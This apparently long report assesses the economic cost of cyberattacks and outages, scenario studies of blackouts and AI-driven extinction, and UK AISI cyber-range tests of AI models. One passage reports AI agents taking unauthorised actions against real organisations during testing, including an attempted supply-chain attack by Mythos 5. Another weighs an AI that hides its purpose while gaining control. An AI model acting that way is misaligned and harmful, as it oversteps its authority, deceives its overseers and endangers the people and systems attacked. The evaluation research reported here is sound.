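On 2 September 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* that it had shut down its systems and that production and sales were "severely disrupted". Its British factories stood idle for about five weeks. By 25 September, JLR had restored enough of its invoicing to start clearing the backlog of payments to suppliers, and limited production resumed on 8 October.

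The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), an independent British body that rates the severity of cyber events, estimates that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). It counts more than 5,000 affected organisations and says the attack was probably the most costly cyber event in British history. The estimate excludes JLR's operations and suppliers abroad.

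Most of the loss came from halted production of cars and parts. JLR made nearly 5,000 fewer vehicles a week during the shutdown, which the centre values at £108 million a week, or £540 million over five weeks. The centre assumed that output would rise at a constant rate from 8 October until early January. If output started near zero, this slow recovery would cost about as much as another six weeks of closure, or roughly £650 million, not counting any production made up later. JLR later reported that production was back to normal by mid-November, so this part of the estimate may be too high.

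JLR bore more than half of the total, according to Dig.watch's *CMC pegs JLR hack at £1.9bn with 5,000 firms affected*. Suppliers bore much of the rest, and some cut pay or laid off staff. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant loss among the suppliers of NotPetya's victims, and the type of product probably explains the difference. A firm that sells packaging to Mondelez can look for another buyer, but a firm that makes door panels for one model of Range Rover has nowhere else to sell them. The British government agreed to guarantee most of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, according to teiss, a cybersecurity news site. The Cyber Monitoring Centre assumed in its estimate that key suppliers would stay solvent.

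United Natural Foods (UNFI), the American grocery distributor that took its ordering systems offline in June 2025, had a smaller loss. The company estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales and $50 million to $60 million in net income, before insurance payments that it expected to be adequate, according to SecurityWeek. It kept some goods moving by hand, and this slower work and spoiled food together cost about $20 million, according to Distribution Strategy's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025).

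Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack* reports that the distributor was shipping close to its usual volume by mid-July. The sales it lost to the attack equaled about 5% of the $7.7 billion it sold that quarter. Shoppers probably lost less, because some shops could buy from other distributors.

### A worldwide outage with no attacker

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world total. Those computers belonged disproportionately to large organisations. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some broadcasters went off air. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

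CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Nearly all were working again ten days later. The company had an incentive to help customers recover and could tell them exactly what had gone wrong. An attacker using the same route would not help and might also destroy data, so the outage is better evidence of how far a fault in shared software can reach than of how long a deliberate attack would last.

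The Cyber Monitoring Centre contrasts CrowdStrike's update, which disrupted thousands of firms directly and at once, with the attack on JLR, which disabled one firm and harmed the others through lost business. NotPetya harmed firms both directly and through lost business.

### Stoppages in 2026

Stanciuc (2026), in *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production*, reviewed Reuters's running list of attacks on American companies and saw a shift from data theft to production stoppages. In August the medical device maker Boston Scientific had trouble processing and shipping orders worldwide, and its Irish plant sent workers home, according to DysruptionHub's *Boston Scientific cyber incident disrupts global operations*. Topping (2026) reports in *Ahold Delhaize cyber incident disrupts grocery orders across the East Coast* that five grocery chains on the US East Coast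 lost online ordering in October, but their shops stayed open.

Apart from attacks on water systems, where reports do mention AI, the most unusual case of the year was in France. Overnight on 11 October, attackers disrupted refrigeration in hundreds of supermarkets, which had to destroy fresh and frozen food. *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (Xinhua, 2026) cites the broadcaster BFM TV for an early count of about 400 shops and possible losses of several million euros. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) puts the number at about 700 shops. Paris prosecutors indicated that the attack had also led to fires, according to *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (Digital Journal, 2026).

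This attack hit OT, and it reached competing chains on the same night because they used equipment from the same supplier. It cost very little compared with the attack on JLR, but it destroyed the stock that would normally protect a shop from a late delivery. Most of the earlier attacks only delayed goods.

The incident that affected the most people may have been the one in November, when Britain's welfare department took its online benefits and pensions services offline. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that millions of people had trouble using the services while investigators looked for the cause.

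| Case | What stopped | How long | Cost, and who estimated it | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | No standard estimate | Manual switching |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Power to part of Kyiv | About 1 hour | No standard estimate | Manual switching |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Shipping, parcels, vaccine and food production | Days to weeks | $1.8bn at eight firms (the firms); $7.3bn at their customers (Crosignani and colleagues) | Paper records, other suppliers, bank credit |
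| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel for the US East Coast | 5 days | $4.4m ransom (the company); wider loss unknown | Undamaged pipeline, fuel by lorry |
| DP World Australia, 2023 | Container collection at four ports | 3 days, plus a week of backlog | No public figure | Ships could still unload |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 (no attacker) | Flights, hospital appointments, office work | Hours to 10 days | $5.4bn at large US firms (Parametrix) | Quick withdrawal, help from the vendor |
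| UNFI, 2025 | Grocery deliveries | Several weeks | $350m to $400m in sales (UNFI) | Manual work, other distributors |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Car production | 5 weeks, then a slow restart | £1.9bn in the UK (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | Loan guarantee, payments to suppliers |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Refrigeration in about 700 shops | Not yet clear | Several million euros (BFM TV) | Other shops and fresh deliveries |

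### Volt Typhoon and preparation for war

American officials have given some of their strongest warnings about intrusions that are not publicly known to have stopped anything. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon has had access since mid-2021 to infrastructure on the US mainland and Guam, a Pacific island that hosts major American bases. The group entered organisations in communications, utilities, transport, shipping and other fields.

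In May 2023, the United States and four allies published a joint warning about the hacking group Volt Typhoon. Microsoft concluded that month, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. They argued that its choice of victims did not fit ordinary spying, since a water utility holds little information of value to spies. China denies involvement.

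Volt Typhoon has been hard to remove. In *China's ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports new research that traces a three-year operation, and cites sources who say it reached Energy Department sites and utilities. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) reports that the group entered hundreds of infrastructure networks.

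These reports are good evidence that a capable state has prepared for sabotage, but they provide much less evidence of how well the sabotage would work. An intruder in a utility's office network may be unable to control its pumps, and one who can control them may be unable to keep them off once staff switch to manual operation. Outsiders cannot determine how effective an attack would be, because governments keep much of the technical evidence secret. Some of the people who interpret that evidence also want more money for defence. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the United States has neither the defences nor the credible threat of retaliation to deal with such operations.

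### Deaths, uncounted attacks and rare events

In these cases, the direct victims generally resumed work within days or weeks, and the losses often spread to firms that had not been attacked. Recovery was quick in large part because most of the physical equipment survived. Maersk could reinstall its software because it still had its ships, cranes and staff.

Few deaths from cyberattacks or outages are on record. The clearest case followed a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital NHS Trust said a year later that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. The true number of deaths is probably higher, since doctors can rarely prove that a delay killed someone who was already seriously ill. Even so, nothing in the public record suggests a death toll close to that of a major earthquake or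 epidemic.

The count of attacks is also unreliable. Stevenson cites an insurer's report that criminals named 7,561 organisations on their leak sites in the first nine months of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier. These are mostly victims that refused to pay. Over the first half of the year, published American data-breach reports fell by 16%, but only 21 states publish them. *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the share of German firms that could confirm a successful attack fell from 87% to 67% in a year, while the share that suspected one without proof rose from 10% to 29%. The industry association Bitkom therefore put German losses from data theft, espionage and sabotage at between €211 billion and €270.8 billion.

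Better counting would not reveal the chance of a disaster that has yet to happen. No cyberattack has blacked out a whole country for weeks in the eleven years since the first Ukrainian power cut. If the chance were a constant *p* each year, the probability of eleven years without such a blackout would be (1 − *p*)<sup>11</sup>, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 24%. The record alone cannot rule out a yearly risk of nearly one in four, although hardly anyone thinks it is that high. The record also gives no reason to expect the kind of $100 billion blackout that some planners have imagined.

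The calculation assumes that attackers' motives and abilities stay the same, but a war between major powers would immediately change both. Russia and Ukraine have been at war, but China and the United States have not.

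## Worst-case scenarios, from a regional blackout to worldwide collapse

Insurers usually estimate future losses from past claims, but no cyberattack has yet blacked out a large part of a rich country, so they use scenario studies to prepare for one. A scenario study assumes an event of a given duration and extent and estimates the losses that would follow, without estimating how likely the event is.

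*Research methodology*, a guide to the scenarios published by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, recommends using scenarios for risks that are poorly understood or hard to quantify, more to encourage "creative thinking about plausible futures" than to make accurate predictions. A blackout scenario estimates what the blackout would cost if it happened. Comparing that blackout with other risks also requires an estimate of its probability, which is usually much weaker than the cost estimate.

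### A blackout across fifteen American states

The best-known scenario of this kind is *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. It describes a July cyberattack that leaves 93 million people without power across 15 US states and Washington DC. Power returns to about half of the affected area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks.

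Much of the harm comes from the failure of other services that need electricity. Water pumps stop, and drinking water becomes scarce. Ports cannot load or unload ships. Shops take only cash, which people struggle to get because few cash machines work. Mobile networks last for some hours, until their backup power runs out. Some older people die from the heat, and some hospital generators fail. By the second week there is looting, and many people stay indoors after dark.

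Cambridge calculated the losses for three versions, which differ mainly in how long the power stays off.

| Version | Time until 90% have power again | Average days without power | Direct losses | Loss to the US economy over five years | Insurance payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 weeks | 3.8 | $61bn | $243bn | $21bn |
| Longer | 3 weeks | 8.1 | $130bn | $544bn | $40bn |
| Extreme | 4 weeks | 13.8 | $223bn | $1,024bn | $71bn |

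The direct losses are mostly sales and output that firms, households and public services lose while the power is off. To get from these to the effect on the whole economy, the researchers assumed that exports from the affected region would stop completely and that consumption and labour productivity there would fall by half. In the standard version, this happens to 29.5% of the US population for an average of 3.78 days. A quarter of a year has about 91 days, so the fall in national consumption for that quarter is:

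0.295 × 0.5 × (3.78 ÷ 91) ≈ 0.0061, or 0.61%

The researchers entered this and similar figures into a standard model of the economy. They also assumed that market confidence would drop by 5% in the standard version and 20% in the extreme one. These are large assumptions to base on judgement, since confidence is hard to measure and harder to predict. The total loss is about four times the direct loss in the standard version and more than four and a half times in the extreme one, partly because firms move away and foreign investors take their money elsewhere. Output in the model still returns to its earlier path before the end of the third year.

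### Are the losses realistic?

The accidental blackout of August 2003, which spread across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada, provides one check on the Lloyd's estimate. Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, writes in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* that it left 50 million people without power for four days and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. That is $20 to $50 per person per day, not adjusted for inflation. The standard version of the Lloyd's scenario comes to about $690 per person per day, or about $170 counting only direct losses.

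Some of this difference is reasonable. A long blackout should cost more per day than a short one because food spoils, fuel runs out and firms lose customers for good. But an estimate may also count spending as lost when people have only postponed it. Chile's nationwide blackout in 2025 reduced economic activity by 35% that day, and the country made up about half of the loss over the following days. The Lloyd's totals therefore look high, though nobody has observed a blackout of this size lasting for weeks in a modern economy.

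These totals, like GDP, are a poor measure of danger. In the standard version, water supply and waste management is the smallest of the 16 categories of direct loss, at $0.07 billion out of $60.9 billion.

Lloyd's (2015) described the scenario as unlikely when it launched the study, but put this class of event well within the one-in-200-year standard that insurers must be able to survive. If the chance were exactly one in 200 each year, the standard version would cost an average of $1.2 billion a year and the extreme version about $5 billion. *Business Blackout* puts the cost of ordinary power interruptions in the United States at about $96 billion a year, two-thirds of it from interruptions of five minutes or less. Knake makes a similar comparison for 2016, when weather cut off 5.2 million American customers and the three cyber incidents that utilities reported to the Department of Energy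 cut off none. An insurer still has reason to worry more about the rare event, because it can pay for small losses every year but a single very large one could bankrupt it.

### A payments failure with a stated probability

Lloyd's (2023) assigned probabilities to a later scenario, again developed with Cambridge, in which a cyberattack disrupts a major payments system and businesses worldwide cannot pay each other. Depending on severity, the world economy loses between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years. The average loss is $3.5 trillion, close to the lower end because the mildest version is by far the most likely. That average would be less than 1% of what the world produces in five years, and the loss in the most extreme version would be about 3%.

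Lloyd's puts the chances of the three versions over the next five years at 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%. These add up to 3.94%, and multiplying that by $3.5 trillion gives the announced expected loss of roughly $140 billion. However, in the same announcement Lloyd's calls the three versions one-in-30-year, one-in-200-year and one-in-1,000-year events, which is inconsistent with those five-year probabilities. An event with a one-in-30 chance each year has a chance of 1 − (29/30)<sup>5</sup>, or about 16%, over five years. If Lloyd's intended the one-in-30-year description, the stated probability of the mildest version is too low by a factor of almost five.

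No payments failure of this kind has happened, so nobody can check either number against experience. Lloyd's also points out that most payment companies run their own software and may share few dependencies, so only an extremely sophisticated attack could affect the whole system. A natural event could cause similar losses. A solar storm in the same series of scenarios costs the world $2.4 trillion, according to The Insurer's *Lloyd's space weather scenario sees $2.4 trillion economic impact*.

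### What a $100 billion blackout would take

None of these scenarios depends on AI, but the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has studied how AI could affect one of them. Its paper *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an AI-enabled attack that does $100 billion of economic damage, and examines whether AI developers should use this scenario to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection.

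GovAI estimates that $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 700 million person-days without power, at a cost of about $143 per person-day. This rate is close to the direct cost in the standard Lloyd's version and well above the rate for the 2003 blackout.

The result depends heavily on that cost per person-day. At the total Lloyd's cost of about $690, losses from a blackout affecting 100 million people would reach $100 billion in a day and a half. At the 2003 cost, it would take between 20 and 50 days. GovAI's figure of one week is a reasonable rough estimate between the two.

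Even the lowest of these figures far exceeds the harm from any cyberattack on record. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most about 56,000 customer-days. The blackout in GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times larger. A customer can be a household of several people, but counting them all would not change the comparison much.

| Event | Person-days without power | Compared with Ukraine, 2015 |
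|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Up to 56,000 | 1 |
| A $10bn blackout, at $143 per person-day | 70 million | 1,200 times |
| North American blackout, 2003 (an accident) | Up to 200 million | 3,600 times |
| Lloyd's, standard version | 350 million | 6,200 times |
| GovAI's $100bn blackout | 700 million | 12,000 times |
| Lloyd's, extreme version | 1.3 billion | 23,000 times |
| Whole world without power for a year | 3 trillion | 53 million times |

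The 2003 blackout was as large as thousands of the attacks on Ukraine's grid combined, and it happened without an attacker. But nobody was working against the operators as they restored power. An attacker who wanted to cause $100 billion of damage would have to keep the power off for days while thousands of engineers tried to restore it.

### Why organisation is the limit

GovAI analysed two broad ways an attack might cause such a blackout and found no single technical skill that would decide whether it succeeded. The main obstacle was the operational capacity to combine different kinds of expertise and coordinate attacks on many targets.

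Developers can't easily test whether an AI model would enable a group to run a large, long operation, and a model that could do this would also be useful for many things other than attacking a grid. Testing would be easier if the obstacle to such an attack were one rare skill, because developers could test for that skill and add protections when a model acquired it.

An AI system that let low-skilled people carry out a $100 billion attack would have to supply nearly all of the expertise and organisation they lack. GovAI thinks such a system would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, so developers would already need strong protections because of those risks. This argument would be weaker if AI systems became good at managing large cyber operations well before they became dangerous in other ways.

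The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. Outside an active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to be what deters them, more than cost, so it is unclear how the risk would change if AI made the attack cheaper for them. Smaller states and wealthy criminal groups are harder to categorise because they have more skill than amateurs, but some of them may have less to lose than a major power. Knake considered states the main threat and doubted that a terrorist organisation would have both the intent and the means, but warned that criminals' growing income could eventually let them buy the necessary capabilities.

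GovAI therefore concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly protections specific to it. A $10 billion attack on the grid appears "qualitatively easier", so GovAI suggests that the lower figure may be more useful for setting capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must take further precautions. At $143 per person-day, an attack of that size would leave 10 million people without power for a week.

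With a lower threshold, a developer would see a warning before AI enabled the largest attacks. It would also cover attacks by people who could never organise one that large. A $10 billion blackout would still be over a thousand times the size of the Ukrainian one, although NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage in total by disabling office computers around the world.

### Losing electricity and industry everywhere

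Most officials who worry about these attacks imagine something regional or limited to one kind of service. For *The Big One* (2026), Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts to describe a major AI-enabled attack. Several pointed to utilities, and one expected an attacker to hit a single sector.

A small group of researchers has studied a much worse scenario, which they call global catastrophic infrastructure loss, in which electricity fails across most of the world and stays off long enough for industry to stop. Possible causes include solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, severe pandemics and coordinated cyberattacks. The researchers spend little time on how a cyberattack could do this, because the response would be much the same whatever the cause.

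A worldwide loss of power would be harder to repair than a regional one, even if the damage in each place were no greater. Japan could draw on its undamaged regions after the 2011 earthquake, but if every region lost power, there would be no outside help. Power stations would need replacement parts from factories that had no electricity. This mutual dependence resembles that of the paired networks of Buldyrev and colleagues, but here the obstacle is the time and material needed for repair.

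*Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares preparing for such a loss with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Protecting the American grid from solar storms and high-altitude nuclear explosions would cost roughly $20 billion, and protecting grids worldwide about $100 billion. The researchers expected protection from cyberattacks to cost even more, so they looked at a cheaper backup, which was to work out in advance how people could produce food and meet other basic needs without modern industry.

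Denkenberger and colleagues estimated a 50% to 88% probability that spending about $40 million on planning for the loss of industry would do more good per dollar than AGI safety research. They used a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The probability is the share of runs in which planning did more good per dollar.

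These percentages don't measure the chance that industry will collapse, or show that a collapse is more likely than an AI disaster. Preparing for a less likely disaster can still be the better use of the next dollar if hardly anyone has done it yet. The inputs are also uncertain. The most favourable result came partly from a poll at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good. The comparison dates from 2021, before the recent rapid progress in AI. David Denkenberger also works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes this kind of preparation.

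### Food without industry

Whether people survived a long worldwide blackout would depend largely on food. Farmers need fuel for tractors, and factories need power to make fertiliser and pesticides. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat without these supplies. In the first year, when farmers could still ration existing stocks, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. After the stocks ran out, they would fall by 35% to 48%.

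A loss of nearly half the world's main crops would cause a famine on a scale that nobody alive has experienced. The share of people who died could be smaller than the share of crops lost, because people could eat grain that farmers now feed to animals and waste less food. But the estimate covers only crop yields, not the difficulty of getting food to a city of ten million people without fuel, refrigeration or working payments. Deaths in some places could therefore be far higher than the fall in yields would suggest.

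The effects would also be uneven. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions might withstand global catastrophes, reports that places where farmers use little fertiliser or pesticide, as many smallholders do, would probably produce as much food as they do now. The review also recommends stockpiling essential industrial goods to use until people can make local substitutes. These stocks would have to last for months or years. Denkenberger and colleagues reject the option of storing several years of food for everyone because it would be too expensive and too slow, and they think that buying so much food would worsen existing malnutrition.

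*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the reverse case, in which farming fails and industry continues. It concludes that it is feasible for the United States to start making enough food in factories before its stocks run out. One of the most promising methods uses natural gas to grow edible bacteria, which companies already do to make animal feed. The study focuses on the United States because it is among the countries most likely to succeed, so poorer countries might not manage it.

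These findings suggest that people could replace much of lost farming with industry, or get by with less productive farming if industry failed. A disaster that stopped both would be much more dangerous, but a cyberattack alone would not change soil, seeds or rainfall.

### Mass death, lasting collapse and extinction

Human extinction needs a different explanation from even a very bad blackout, so the two should not be treated as points on one scale. A famine that killed 1% of the world's population would kill about 82 million people, more than the Second World War did by most estimates, and leave over eight billion alive. A famine that killed 99% would be far worse, but it would not be extinction, because about 82 million people would survive.

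Irreversible collapse lies between mass death and extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as a permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, even if people survive. The recovered society would not have to resemble the present one, so a world that lost its electricity grid and slowly built a different but viable civilisation would not count.

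According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an argument for extinction must separately establish that something goes wrong, that the harm spreads around the world, that attempts to stop it fail, and that survival and recovery fail too. Evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the next. *Business Blackout* is about an early step, and the studies of worldwide infrastructure loss assume the middle ones. Neither gives a reason to think that every group of people would die, including those who already grow their own food and use little electricity.

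Lasting collapse is harder to assess. The world had over a billion people before it had electric power, so neither human survival nor a complex society requires electricity. But survivors today would have fewer of the skills and tools that people used then, and far more of them would be living in cities when the disaster began. Denkenberger and colleagues treat a failure to recover as a real possibility, though there is no modern example to test this against. Supporters of an "accumulative" view of existential risk argue that repeated smaller shocks might also wear down the ability to recover.

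A cyberattack might also do more harm by starting a war than by cutting off power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could make attackers harder to identify, which could increase the risk of war. Knake expected the American public to demand a forceful response to a major attack on the grid, and thought traditional military action was more likely than a retaliatory cyberattack. If the countries involved had nuclear weapons, the war could kill far more people than any blackout would.

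### How hard extinction would be

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published a study of extinction risk from AI in 2025. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

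The team examined three possible routes: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, radiation and cooling of the climate would probably leave survivors.
- **Disease.** Vermeer considers this a plausible route, but a disease would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.
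- **Climate change.** Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone. Deliberate production of far stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise this without international monitors stopping it.

The report was more cautious about disease than Vermeer's article. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as neither establishing nor ruling out disease as a route to extinction.

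In Vermeer's account, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need an objective that led it to cause extinction, and control over the physical systems that could bring it about. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after human society had begun to collapse. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail, but they thought someone could plausibly create an AI that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

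The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects to RAND's sceptical conclusion because many leading AI researchers warn of this outcome. The number of worried researchers does not by itself explain how everyone would die. A stronger reason for caution about RAND's study is that three people can examine only the routes they think of, and an AI much more capable than they are might find another. The study is good evidence that it would be difficult to cause extinction through three familiar dangers, but much weaker evidence about dangers nobody has yet described.

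A worldwide failure of infrastructure was not one of the three routes, and it fits poorly with Vermeer's fourth requirement. Data centres need electricity, and people maintain the power stations, make the spare parts and deliver the fuel. An AI that shut all of this down while it still depended on those people would probably shut itself down too, and could not go on to kill the survivors. An AI with enough robots to run mines, factories and power stations by itself would not have this problem, but it would be dangerous even without a cyberattack on the grid.

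## Controlled tests of AI models in cyberattack and defence

Deliberately causing a large blackout would take a great deal of skill, and AI could supply some of it. To find out how much, researchers let AI models attack simulated networks and record how far they get. Scores rose quickly in 2026. In April no model could complete the British government's simulated attack on an industrial control system, but in May one model completed it in three of ten attempts. Researchers have also begun to test how well AI models find faults for defenders to fix.

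### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network where testers watch people or AI systems carry out or stop attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Experts build AISI's ranges from computers, services and deliberate weaknesses, arranged in a sequence of steps, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The sequence begins after the attacker has got into the network.

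The model works alone, trying something, reading the result and deciding what to do next until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Testers measure the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On the ranges, AISI generally stops an attempt at 100 million tokens. That many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

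AISI publishes the average number of steps a model completed and the number of attempts in which it reached the end. Individual attempts can differ widely from the average. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on a 32-step range, but it completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps ((10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7).

Ten attempts is a small sample. If a model succeeds in three of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate is about 7% to 65%. For six of ten, it is 26% to 88%, so an improvement from three to six may be partly luck.

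Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try again. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%, in three independent attempts and 97% in ten. A failed attempt on a test range uses only computing time, but on a real network it might alert the owner, who could then lock the attacker out.

### Results from the two British ranges

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. Performance improved by a similar amount each time the testers multiplied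 the computing budget by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Neither could finish the Cooling Tower range at that point. Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office IT, and so did GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Their failures therefore gave little information about how well they could handle industrial controllers.

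In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished both ranges. An earlier version with the same name had failed a few weeks before, so a single test before a model's release can miss later improvements.

| Model | Month of report (2026) | The Last Ones finished | Cooling Tower finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | No |
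| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI also sets shorter tasks that each test one skill, and rates them by how long a human expert would take. It uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold per year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year.

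Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not say by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of those.

### Results for newer models

Closed models are those that people can use only through a service the developer controls. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven out of ten attempts. These figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI announced no further range results on its blog between then and late October.

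AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and an accident during earlier testing may be part of the reason. In a routine cyber test, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The previous version, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. A person rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests.

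Most of the evidence on the latest models therefore comes from their developers and from companies that work with them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 on its internal cyber tests. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 59% of the time on long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices in which nobody had planted a weakness, up from 34 for Sol. It solved none of the hardest challenges, and its evasion score hardly changed, from 51% to 52%.

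Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. But when OpenAI staff gave Astra long sessions against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found ways into both, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. The rating means Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The tests mostly covered browsers, databases, phones and operating systems, which are closer to office IT than to waterworks equipment.

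### Planning an attack on an industrial plant

In a study from October 2026, Frenos, a company that sells security products, asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as those that monitor water treatment. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan, as Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*.

Three of the models that Frenos regarded as among the most advanced succeeded in about 90% of their attempts, while another three succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, higher than any in the second group, and the best American one scored 5.2%.

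If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, and chance alone would not explain gaps this wide. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether the low scorers lacked the skill or refused to help. Frenos also has a commercial interest in showing that industrial systems need more protection, although this does not make its figures wrong.

The models in this study also had to do much less than a real attacker would. They did not have to carry out their plans, and Frenos gave them information about the potential targets, which may be one of the hardest parts of a real attack to obtain. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reviews about 40 recent attacks on industrial organisations and concludes that the ones that reached machinery differed mainly in how well the attacker understood it.

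The study may still understate what the models could do. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers guided the models with fairly simple software, and that a better set-up might have raised their scores. Even a poorly planned attack may cause trouble, because unexpected commands can disturb industrial equipment even when the attack fails.

### Which omissions make the scores too high

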